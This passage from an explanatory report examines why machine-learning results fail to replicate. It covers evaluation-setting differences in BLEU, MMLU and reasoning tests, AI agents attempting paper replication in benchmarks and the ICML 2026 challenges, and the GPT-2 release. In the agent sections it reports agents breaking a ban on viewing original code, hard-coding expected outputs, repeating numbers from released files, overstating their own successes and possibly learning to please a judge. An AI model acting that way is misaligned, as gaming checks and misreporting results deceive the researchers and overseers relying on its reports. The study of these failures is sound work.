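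Studies that use medical records are harder still to replicate, because a replicator may have to reconstruct the set of patients as well as the code. Raff and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Johnson, Pollard and Mark, which found that papers on predicting patient deaths did not describe their data well enough for others to collect comparable data. The strongest figure comes from text mining, where Dakota and Kübler (2017) traced 80% of failed reproductions to a lack of information about the datasets, as reported in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022). Text mining researchers often build their own datasets, so the share is probably lower in fields with standard ones. The figure is still consistent with the work of Gundersen and colleagues, whose replications failed for all five papers with a mismatched dataset.

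### What happened to the claimed gains

With seven working programs, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could also compare the new deep learning methods with a few simple ones, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked. They ran each new method with its authors' best settings and tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset. Six of the seven deep learning methods did not consistently beat the simple ones. On one dataset of product reviews, a list of the most popular items had the hidden item in its top five for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the deep learning method.

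The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Its lead over an older linear method was at most 5%, and on one dataset that lead disappeared on the measure both methods had been tuned for. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer study, covered more papers and similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible deep learning methods.

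In most of these cases the new method worked as described, and the missing information concerned the older methods it was compared with. Few of the papers explained how those methods were tuned. MCRec's evaluation code computed a standard ranking score in an unusual way that its paper did not mention. It also measured test scores repeatedly during training and reported the best value for each measure. Test scores go up and down as training continues, so the best of many readings overstates how well the method will do on new data. A replicator who trained the same network and measured it once, at the end, would probably get a lower score.

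Researchers found much the same thing in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a photograph of one bird species lands near others of that species. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) compared 14 methods published between 2006 and 2019. They gave every method the same starting network and image preparation, tuned each on separate validation data and averaged ten training runs. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class for six of the 14 methods and the starting network.

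| Method | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network, no further training | — | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2% | 78.5% | 72.6% |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3% | 84.5% | 76.1% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |

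Many papers had reported that newer methods were more than twice as accurate as the contrastive method. In this comparison of 14 methods, the contrastive method scored highest on birds, and the best newer methods beat it by less than four points on cars and products.

Part of the reported gap between newer and older methods came from poor implementations of the older ones. The contrastive method learns from pairs of images. A batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs, but an influential 2016 program used only one pair for every two images, or 16 pairs. Later papers kept quoting low scores that seem to have come from this program. Other papers tested their own method on a strong starting network and compared it with older methods on a weak one. On the bird images, two common starting networks were 7.6 points apart before any training.

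Unreported details accounted for some of the rest. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the released code for several recent ones also varied the size and shape of the crop. The code for one 2019 paper froze part of the starting network during training, which the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, this improved results on the bird images by two points.

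Musgrave and colleagues did not try to match each paper's original number, so their study doesn't count failed reproductions. They also didn't test each difference separately, so how much of the gain disappeared because of the crops and how much because of the weak baselines cannot be determined. Testing every method under the same protocol can also be unfair. FastAP did poorly with 32 images per batch, but caught up with the other methods on bird images when the batch size rose to 256.

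### How the same translations get different BLEU scores

The effect of a missing evaluation detail is easier to isolate, because researchers can score the same outputs in several ways. Post did this for BLEU, the main automatic measure of machine translation at the time. BLEU scores a program's translation out of 100, based on how many of its words and short phrases (up to four words) also appear in a human reference translation.

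The share of a translation's words that match a reference depends on how the program splits text into words. Suppose the reference is "It works." and the translation is "It works!" If the program splits only at spaces, one of the two words matches, because "works!" is not the same as "works." If it treats punctuation marks as separate words, two of three match, so the share rises from 50% to 67% for the same translation.

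Post took the output of one translation system from a 2017 competition and varied only the preparation of the text. These are the scores in two of the 12 language directions.

| Preparation of the text | English to Finnish | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Common tool for splitting off punctuation | 22.2 | 31.2 |
| The same, with hyphenated compounds split | 22.6 | 31.7 |
| Competition's official script | 22.0 | 33.0 |
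| Official script, ignoring capital letters | 22.4 | 34.2 |
| Common tool, with rare words replaced by a placeholder | 25.4 | 31.4 |

The first three rows are all reasonable choices, but their scores differ by up to 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers report. The last row simulates a mistake. Older translation systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher who does the same to the reference translation gives the system credit for every matching placeholder. A similar error in an early version of Post's own research workflow had changed scores by half a point, and it partly prompted the study.

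Authors seldom gave enough detail for readers to correct for these choices. Post checked seven influential papers, and in four it was unclear how BLEU had been computed. One of the four was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The missing detail made the original score hard to match exactly, but it didn't stop people from rebuilding the transformer many times.

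Post addressed this with SacreBLEU, a free program that handles the reference translations itself. It also prints a one-line record of every setting, which authors can paste into a paper.

### One language model with three MMLU scores

Discrepancies were larger for language models. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran it on Meta's LLaMA models for a public ranking, the scores were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff found the cause by running three evaluation programs on the same models.

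The programs used the same questions with slightly different wording around them, and they differed in what counted as an answer:

- The test's original program looks at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next word and takes the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else.
- HELM, from Stanford University, lets the model write its answer and marks anything other than the correct letter as wrong.
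- The Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

The third approach can penalise long answers. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If a model gives each part a probability of one half, an answer with three parts gets 1/8 and one with six parts gets 1/64, whichever is correct. (A program can adjust for length, which is one more setting to report.)

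| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the Harness and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it had led comfortably. GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored barely better than guessing under the other two programs, gained seven points. The size and even the direction of the change depend on the model, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of MMLU score into another.

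Hugging Face points out that someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the Harness would get 48.8%, compare it with the published figure of about 64%, and conclude that the training had gone badly wrong. Hugging Face needed answers from LLaMA's developers when it searched for the cause of the gap. In a discussion thread on Hugging Face, one user complained that Meta had used custom prompts without disclosing them, though another got close to the published score with HELM.

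EleutherAI has since changed the Harness to agree with the original program, so a paper now has to give the Harness version as well as its name. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM tested the major models itself with nearly uniform prompts, published every prompt and answer, and compared its scores with the developers' scores. Differences between evaluation programs remain a problem. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen evaluation programs for AI models and reports that scores on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 points.

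### Reasoning tests and the 2026 reporting standards

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so evaluating them involves more settings. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined tests of mathematical reasoning, including the popular AIME'24. That test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Earlier papers had averaged scores over one to 64 attempts per problem, using different evaluation programs and settings.

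Researchers varied evaluation settings one at a time on trained models. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing a related setting moved them by up to eight. A tight limit on answer length lowered scores by cutting answers off, and leaving out the standard question format also lowered them.

They found differences of up to eight points among five computer clusters running the same model, but this figure probably overstates the effect of hardware. Scores on such a short test vary a lot with the seed, so five averages of ten runs each would typically span four or five points by chance. The comparison of two evaluation programs is even weaker evidence because each score averages only three runs. One model scored 26.6% under both programs, while another scored 22.2% under one and 17.7% under the other.

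More importantly, some reported gains did not hold up when published models were tested again under one fixed procedure, with the best settings for each. Several teams had taken a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reported gains for three such models, called Open-RS, were 10% to 15% on several tests. In the new tests on AIME'24, these models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for DeepSeek's original, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Another model, DeepScaleR, kept its advantage with 37.0%, and training on worked solutions from larger models also produced gains that held up.

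Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded the trained models, so retraining mistakes can't explain the missing gains. The explanation must be the way the original teams tested their models, or luck. For Open-RS, the published score was misleading and the replicated one was sound, whereas in the LLaMA case the replicator's score would have been the misleading one.

Evaluation settings also affect the scores of the most capable models. Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, announced that they would extend their joint work on reporting. AISI released the methods, settings and results of its research on how test conditions change the scores of models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5, on tests that include FrontierMath,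 Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Scores depended heavily on how much text a model may produce while working on a problem and whether it is told if its answers are correct. AISI also cites an earlier round of international tests, which found that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

AISI's results use a shared format for recording evaluations, which Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, introduced. EvalEval asks developers to disclose seven things:

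1. how the model picks its words
2. how much reasoning it may do
3. how long its answers may be
4. the evaluation program and its version
5. how the program handles long inputs
6. the test set
7. the number of attempts

With a complete record, readers would have seen at once why LLaMA-65B had two MMLU scores. The record wouldn't have made the scores agree, and it depends on developers filling it in.

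### When people do the scoring

Many language studies ask people to judge a program's output, for example by rating how fluent a summary is. The evaluation then consists largely of the instructions given to raters, the choice of examples, the raters' background and pay, and the way their ratings were turned into a score. If the researchers did not write these details down, a replicator can't recover them from code.

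Anya Belz and colleagues (2023) concluded that it was impossible to assess the reproducibility of earlier human evaluations in language research. They named three obstacles in their paper's title: missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws. Missing information is harder to recover when authors don't respond, because they may be the only people who still know it. Belz, Thomson, Reiter and Mille called the situation a reproducibility crisis in a second paper that year. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites both papers.

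A reply from the original researchers can make a replication possible. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeats a human evaluation of a program that detects translation errors, and thanks the original researchers for their help. This fits Raff's experience with email, though human evaluations may depend on such help even more than algorithms do. A programmer who gets no reply can test guesses about a missing setting until the program works, but someone repeating a survey of human raters has no similar way to tell when the instructions are right.

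### Failing to build a method and failing to match its score

A replicator who gets a lower score than the published one may have implemented the method incorrectly. They may also have implemented it correctly but scored it differently, as with the imagined copy of LLaMA-65B. Or the published score may have depended on an unusual data split or a lucky run, as seems to have happened with SpectralCF and Open-RS. These three cases look the same at first, and the replicator's natural response is to search for a bug in the training code, which wastes time in the second and third cases.

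Trained weights help a replicator tell whether a gap in scores comes from evaluation or training. Suppose a paper reports 64% and the replicator's model gets 49%. The replicator can run the authors' model through the same evaluation program. If it also gets 49%, the scoring explains the gap. If it gets 64%, something went wrong in training. When the authors have released no weights, the replicator can try the program on another public model with a known score, but this is less reliable because changing programs affects some models more than others. In Hugging Face's tests, switching from the original program to the Harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and Falcon-40B's by only three.

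When evaluation code is missing, other researchers cannot confirm the reported score. This is a serious loss for science, since a result that nobody can check should carry little weight. It matters much less to someone who wants to use the method. A translation system, for example, produces the same translations however its developers computed BLEU, so a user can judge them by some other test.

How authors split off and clean the test data affects only the score, but how they select and transform the training data is part of the method. A replicator who crops the training images incorrectly trains a different network, which may itself be worse.

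Replicators also use evaluation scores while building a model, to choose settings and to find out whether a change helped, so a misleading score can lead them to make worse choices. When developers train a language model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, the program that checks the answers usually supplies the reward. Without that program, a replicator lacks part of the training method as well as a way to measure the outcome.

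Replication studies rarely distinguish between failing to implement a method and implementing it but getting different scores. Both Raff and Gundersen's team judged success mainly by comparing their results with the published ones, so some of their failures may be methods that worked but scored differently, though neither study shows how many. Their failure rates are therefore better evidence of how often people could not confirm a paper's results than of how often they could not implement its method.

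## How often can AI agents rebuild a result from the paper alone?

Since 2025, researchers have also used AI agents to replicate papers. These agents are language models that can write files, run commands and read the output, and they keep working until they end the attempt or run out of time. A study can give several agents the same papers under the same conditions, which would be very expensive with people. Each attempt also leaves a detailed log, which helps researchers tell whether an agent failed to build the method or ran it and got a different score from the paper's.

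In *PaperBench*, an early test of this kind from OpenAI, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and up to 12 hours for each. The agents were allowed to browse the web but not to open the papers' original code or anyone else's replication. Agents broke this rule in ten of 646 runs, which were given a score of zero. Each agent had to submit a program that regenerates the paper's results, and the researchers ran it on a clean machine so that fresh results could not be confused with numbers the agent had typed in.

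A language model then graded the work against a list of requirements that the researchers had written for each paper with one of its authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements, covering whether the code looks correct, whether it ran and whether the results match. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it met, not the share of papers it reproduced. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less.

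With new instructions and no option to stop early, o1's score improved to 24.4%. In a simpler version of the test, which grades only whether the code looks correct, it scored 43.4%. Much of its code therefore looked right to the judge but did not reproduce the published results.

On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while people with or studying for a PhD in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours. The human figure comes from the best of three people on each paper, so it represents a good replicator rather than an average one. In a longer run, o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

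PaperBench gave its agents each paper along with a sheet of clarifications from the paper's authors, so the agents started with answers to some of the questions that Raff had to send by email. The scores also come from models that are now long out of date. A newer model might do better partly because its training data included the authors' code, almost all of which is online.

### Three levels of release

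*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 without filling in their missing details. It sorts the papers by what their authors had released.

| Released by the authors | What the agent has to do | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the evaluation | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 33 | 27% |
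| No code (the data are public) | Write the method from the paper | 33 | 15% |

For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result in advance, from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the central claim. One paper, for example, presents a new way to adapt a vision-language model and reports 79.42% accuracy on a public image dataset. The agent was given this figure and had to reach it, within a stated tolerance, in an experiment it ran itself. It had to work out the settings from the paper and the released files. Each experiment had a limit of up to 96 hours on an H100 GPU, based on an estimate of how much time it needed.

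Four agents tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. All four did worst on the papers without code, where they had to write it themselves, and together succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best when code was available, reproducing 14 of the 34 papers with everything released and nine of the 33 without weights. On the 33 papers without code, it reproduced four and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced five.

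These rates are based on few papers. The 95% interval for the 41% rate runs from about 26% to 58%, and for the 15% rate from about 7% to 31%. DeepSeek's drop from 41% with everything to 12% without code is too large to attribute to chance, but its drop to 27% without weights could be chance. The other three agents succeeded about as often without weights as with them. The results therefore support the view that missing code makes replication harder, but they don't show whether missing weights do.

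Missing code may not explain the whole drop either. The groups contain different papers, as in Gundersen and colleagues' comparison of human replications, and the papers without code may describe their methods less fully or propose methods that are harder to build.

The most important limit is that Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models, because of the cost. The best AI agents available in 2026 would probably have higher success rates than the 41%, 27% and 15% reported, but the study does not show by how much.

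Agents failed on most RECLAIM papers even when the authors had released everything, whereas recent models succeed on nearly all of CORE-Bench, an earlier test of rerunning published code. Paper selection may explain some of the gap. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results are known to reproduce from the released code, while RECLAIM checked that the files were there and accessible but did not first reproduce the results.

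### Where the attempts went wrong

A language model read the log of each attempt and assigned it one main outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful experiment but missed the target number | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Wrote the method but never checked it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file, such as the wrong weights | 38 |
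| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number found in the released files | 9 |
| Not classified | 28 |

(One of the 73 successes counts here as measuring the wrong file.)

The most common mistake was to implement the method from its description and report the output without checking any part of the implementation. Of the 63 cases, 38 involved papers without code. This mistake and running the wrong experiment together account for 62 of the 132 attempts on papers without code.

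Successful agents checked each part of a method they rebuilt against a number in the paper before using much computing time on it. If a paper gives the number of weights in its network and the accuracy of a simple baseline, an agent can discover within minutes that it has built a network of the wrong size or split the data wrongly. Without such numbers, it discovers the error only when the final score is wrong, and that score doesn't show where the error is. Raff's finding that papers with more tables were somewhat easier to reproduce fits this explanation. Intermediate results may be among the more useful things a paper can contain, but documentation surveys do not count them.

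When agents ran the wrong experiment, the benchmark's design was partly the cause. A typical paper reports results for several datasets and model sizes, and the agents had to work out which combination the target number belonged to. Someone replicating a paper for their own purposes would choose the experiment themselves.

According to the logs, agents ran the authors' own main program in 58 of the 73 successful attempts (79%) and 160 of the 299 classified failures (54%). This comparison exaggerates the program's benefit, because only papers with code have one, and those papers were easier anyway. Among papers with code, agents ran it in about 97% of the successes and at least 77% of the failures, so running it was nearly necessary for success but far from sufficient. Agents that had to change the released code and still succeeded reported their changes and showed that these did not affect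 the result.

The two strongest agents checked their work more often than the two weakest, but were no better at choosing the right released file. For seven papers, the description or settings file released with the model contradicts the paper, so even a careful agent has to guess which to follow.

Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget. Agents stopped earliest on the 12 most expensive papers, where they used 6.2% of the available time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. More computing power would not have helped most of the failed attempts, because the agents chose to stop before their budget ran out.

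Early stopping also makes it harder to attribute failures to missing details. Raff kept trying to reproduce some papers for years, but an agent may try one value for an unstated setting, get a poor score and stop. That failure is due partly to the paper's omission and partly to the agent not trying another value. The benchmark doesn't separate the two causes, so the low success rate without code reflects the agents' persistence as well as the completeness of the papers.

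The grading is fairly reliable overall, but less so for any single attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each attempt from its logs and output files, recomputing results when needed, and did not accept the agent's own report as proof. Those reports were unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, of which the grader confirmed ten, while DeepSeek's agent reported only 19 and the grader credited it with 27. People also scored nearly all the attempts without seeing the grader's marks. Agreement between them and the grader on which attempts succeeded had an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. If the people had counted 73 successes, as the grader did, the two lists would have about 60 in common.

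Nobody tried to reproduce the 100 papers by hand, which matters most for the 76 attempts that ran the right experiment but got a different number from the published one. In those attempts, the agent may have made a small mistake or had an unlucky seed, or the published number may be wrong. All the models are also newer than the papers, so they may have learned some of the released code in training. That would raise the success rates for papers with code and make the gap between papers with and without code look larger than it is.

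### Removing code one function at a time

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a controlled test, which would remove something from a paper or its code and leave everything else the same. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, used four papers with working code and deleted between one and five functions, which averaged about 26 lines each. The agent received the rest of the code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report the results. An attempt passed only if every result was within 5% of what the original code produces.

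| Functions removed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36.5% | 31.8% | 35.3% | 27.1% |
| Two | 9.6% | 9.6% | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Two, if the first rate simply applied twice | 13.3% | 10.1% | 12.5% | 7.3% |

With five functions removed, most of the models hardly ever succeeded. Kim and colleagues describe the fall from one function to two as precipitous, but most of it is expected when an agent has to restore both functions to succeed. An agent that can restore one function 36.5% of the time should restore two about 13% of the time, even if removing the second makes the first no harder to restore. The last row of the table gives this expected rate for each model. The three larger models came fairly close to it, and only GPT-4o mini did clearly worse. The attempts with two functions missing also had to pass more tests, about nine on average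 instead of six.

The chance of success depends heavily on the agent. By the same calculation, an agent with GPT-4o's rate would have about a 0.5% chance of filling five independent gaps. One that filled each gap 90% of the time would fill all five 59% of the time. Much better models might therefore have only moderate difficulty with a number of missing details that early-2025 models could not handle.

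A paper may describe a function that has been deleted from its code, so deleting functions doesn't directly test what happens when the paper omits details. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this in a second experiment, where they also hid the paper's text. When one function was missing, GPT-4o succeeded 30 times out of 85 with the paper and 29 times without it. The agents could often work out what the missing function did from the code around it. As more functions were removed, success fell faster without the paper, reaching zero when four were missing. Details missing from the text seem to matter little when most of the code is available and much more when it isn't, which fits the results people got in reruns and independent reproductions.

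Trial and error was also important. The agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time, but some recovered by reading the error message and fixing the code. GPT-4o succeeded 35.3% of the time when it could choose its next step, and 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence without debugging. Given five tries at each task, it got at least one right 48.2% of the time, but a replicator who has only the paper may not be able to tell which of five different answers is right.

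In AutoExperiment, a program compares the numbers, so no AI judge is needed. Kim and colleagues shortened some experiments, for example by training for fewer steps, but when they checked 92 attempts against the full-length versions, the verdicts nearly always agreed. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because they kept only papers with well-documented code that closely matches the text, and participants in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge had already replicated all four. Typical papers leave out more details. The code was also public, so the models may have memorized some of the deleted functions, which may also explain why the text made so little difference at first. But they can't have memorized all of the code, because they failed completely when four functions and the text were missing.

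The main results measure the effect of how many functions are missing, not what each one does, so they can't show whether a missing loss function does more damage than missing data preparation. An experiment that deleted one kind of detail at a time from both the code and the text would directly test which omissions matter most, and current agents would make it practical.

### An agent trained to fill the gaps

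If agents fail because they choose the wrong experiment or don't check their work, better programming skills alone would not help much. Falck, Sabri and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026). They argue that developers train agents mostly on well-defined problems, whereas a paper compresses the research behind it and always leaves details for the reader to infer.

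Replica is a collection of 310 tasks built from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to recreate the figure by running an experiment. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of one H200 GPU, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday plans the work and passes much of the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5. On machine learning tasks like those it trained on, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without Faraday in 73% of cases. On the other 68 tasks, which come from papers that apply AI to the sciences, it outperformed both in 60% of cases, and its average score was 6% higher than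 Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Giving Codex better instructions closed only a little of the gap.

Since Faraday used GPT-5.5 for the coding, its lead over GPT-5.5 probably came from better decisions about what to build and test. Falck and colleagues found that Faraday implemented the mechanism behind a claim, while other agents sometimes hard-coded the expected output. It also scaled experiments down while keeping to the paper's scope, and avoided shortcuts that would make its results look better. Training improved these skills, which are close to the ones that the failed attempts in RECLAIM lacked.

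A judge running on GPT-5.5 rated each attempt from 0 to 1 on five things: how closely the figure matches the original, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it was honest. The overall score is the average. An attempt could do well on the last four even if its figure looked different from the original, so the scores don't measure how often any of these agents reproduced a result.

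Faraday also trained on this judge's ratings, so it may have learned how to get high ratings from the judge as well as how to replicate papers. Falck and colleagues had 20 people with research training rank attempts. These rankers also preferred Faraday's attempts in cases where the judge had rated them higher, which supports the judge's ratings in those cases but provides little evidence about cases where the judge rated another agent higher.

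The small experiments limit what a good score means. An hour on part of a GPU can show that a method beats its rival on a small problem, but not that the published number is right. Contamination is also hard to rule out because the papers are so famous. Even when a figure is removed from the file, a model may still know it from training on the paper, discussions of it or public implementations. The tasks therefore test judgement under tight limits better than they test whether the text of an unfamiliar paper is enough to rebuild its result.

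### The ICML 2026 papers

Two projects in the summer of 2026 used agents to reproduce papers from a whole conference instead of a benchmark. The larger, the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, ran from 15 July to 2 August. Participants picked a paper, used a coding agent to test its claims and published a "logbook" of the experiments. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes the rules, the automated judge that checked each logbook and the $4,000 in prizes.

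Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and full reproductions of 266 (12%). It found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

The papers outside the 12% are not necessarily wrong or impossible to replicate. Many of the other claims remained unsettled because the authors had not released what was needed or because participants had tested them only on a small scale. The 12% also doesn't measure how often agents succeed from the paper alone, because the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* point agents to the authors' code if it exists and ask for an independent attempt only if it doesn't. Participants also chose their own papers and could pick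 ones that looked easy.

Small-scale tests were a particular problem. The instructions allow a "toy" experiment only when the real one is unavailable or infeasible, and require a clear label. But Hugging Face had free computing credits for only 750 people, and toy results could earn points. In one logbook from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena studied a paper on how language models process very long texts. The experiment gave ten maths problems to a small Claude model, which solved three. It did not run the paper's method, yet JIghomena expected a point for each of two toy-scale claims.

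A claim could also be declared false without a failed experiment. One participant's *Falsification logbook* declares all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning false after a few seconds of computing, without running any models. It recalculates the paper's own figures and finds, for instance, that a stated drop of 45% should have been about 35%. That correction is useful if it is right, but it doesn't show whether the experiment can be replicated.

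According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told the judge not to trust an agent's assessment of its own work and rechecked every claim to have proved a paper wrong. Some of those claims were wrong, but others held up, and several authors who heard about the findings confirmed them and began making corrections. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different loss function from the one in its theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. The last two are the kinds of gap between text and code that earlier studies had found by hand.

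The second project covered fewer papers in more depth. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of submissions. Its system downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 104 of the papers had open code and that SAI completed reproductions of 105. SAI confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight.

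These figures also make the papers look worse than the evidence justifies. The median paper scored 28% to 30%, but the score included experiments that SAI had not run, had stopped early or did not have the hardware for. When SAI excluded those, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, which is still low for the conference's most highly rated papers. Low scores usually came from code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken dependencies and results that did not match.

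Even a skilled replicator could not have solved a few of the problems. Four papers depended on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn. Another reported scores from a judge model, but its code included neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. According to one paper, its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Someone working from the text alone would have trained the smaller share and might not have known why the results were worse.

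RECLAIM also tested much cheaper results than the two ICML projects. SAI estimated that rerunning an oral paper in full would cost about $8,900 at the median, more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. RECLAIM targeted one inexpensive result per paper, so an attempt cost about $12, and a confirmed reproduction cost $66 including failed attempts. At that price, a replicator can afford to try many guesses at a missing detail, including one that authors withheld on purpose. Checking every claim at full scale is still too expensive for most people, even when no details are missing.

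## What happened when developers withheld details on purpose?

Most authors in the studies so far did not want to make their work hard to replicate, but the developers of some well-known AI systems deliberately withheld important parts. Other groups then tried to rebuild them. Three cases are well documented: OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (2025) and Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3 (2024).

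### GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, along with a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

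OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to gain time for a debate about publication. Over the next nine months it released versions with 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters. Meanwhile, in an early example of managed access, it partnered with four research organisations to study the model, under legal agreements or through a secure interface (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

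Replicators had less to work out than the list of withheld items suggests, because GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of GPT, OpenAI's previous language model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The release of the small model also included the program that splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments the model reads.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was among the first to announce a full-size copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. Google lent him the specialised chips for the main training run, which took about a week. He had to guess how OpenAI had used dropout, changed the learning rate during training and joined web pages into training sequences. He also replaced Adam, the optimizer he believed OpenAI had used, because it needed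 too much memory.

Leahy first thought he had roughly matched GPT-2, but his evaluation code was flawed and he had let training and test data mix. With OpenAI's help, he got proper perplexity figures, which he published in an *Addendum*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

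| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model generated text even as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so he blamed his training set-up and hyperparameters. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he stopped working on the model and decided not to release it.

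Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, came much closer. They released their version in August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided free. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had presented in May, and kept its hyperparameters almost unchanged.

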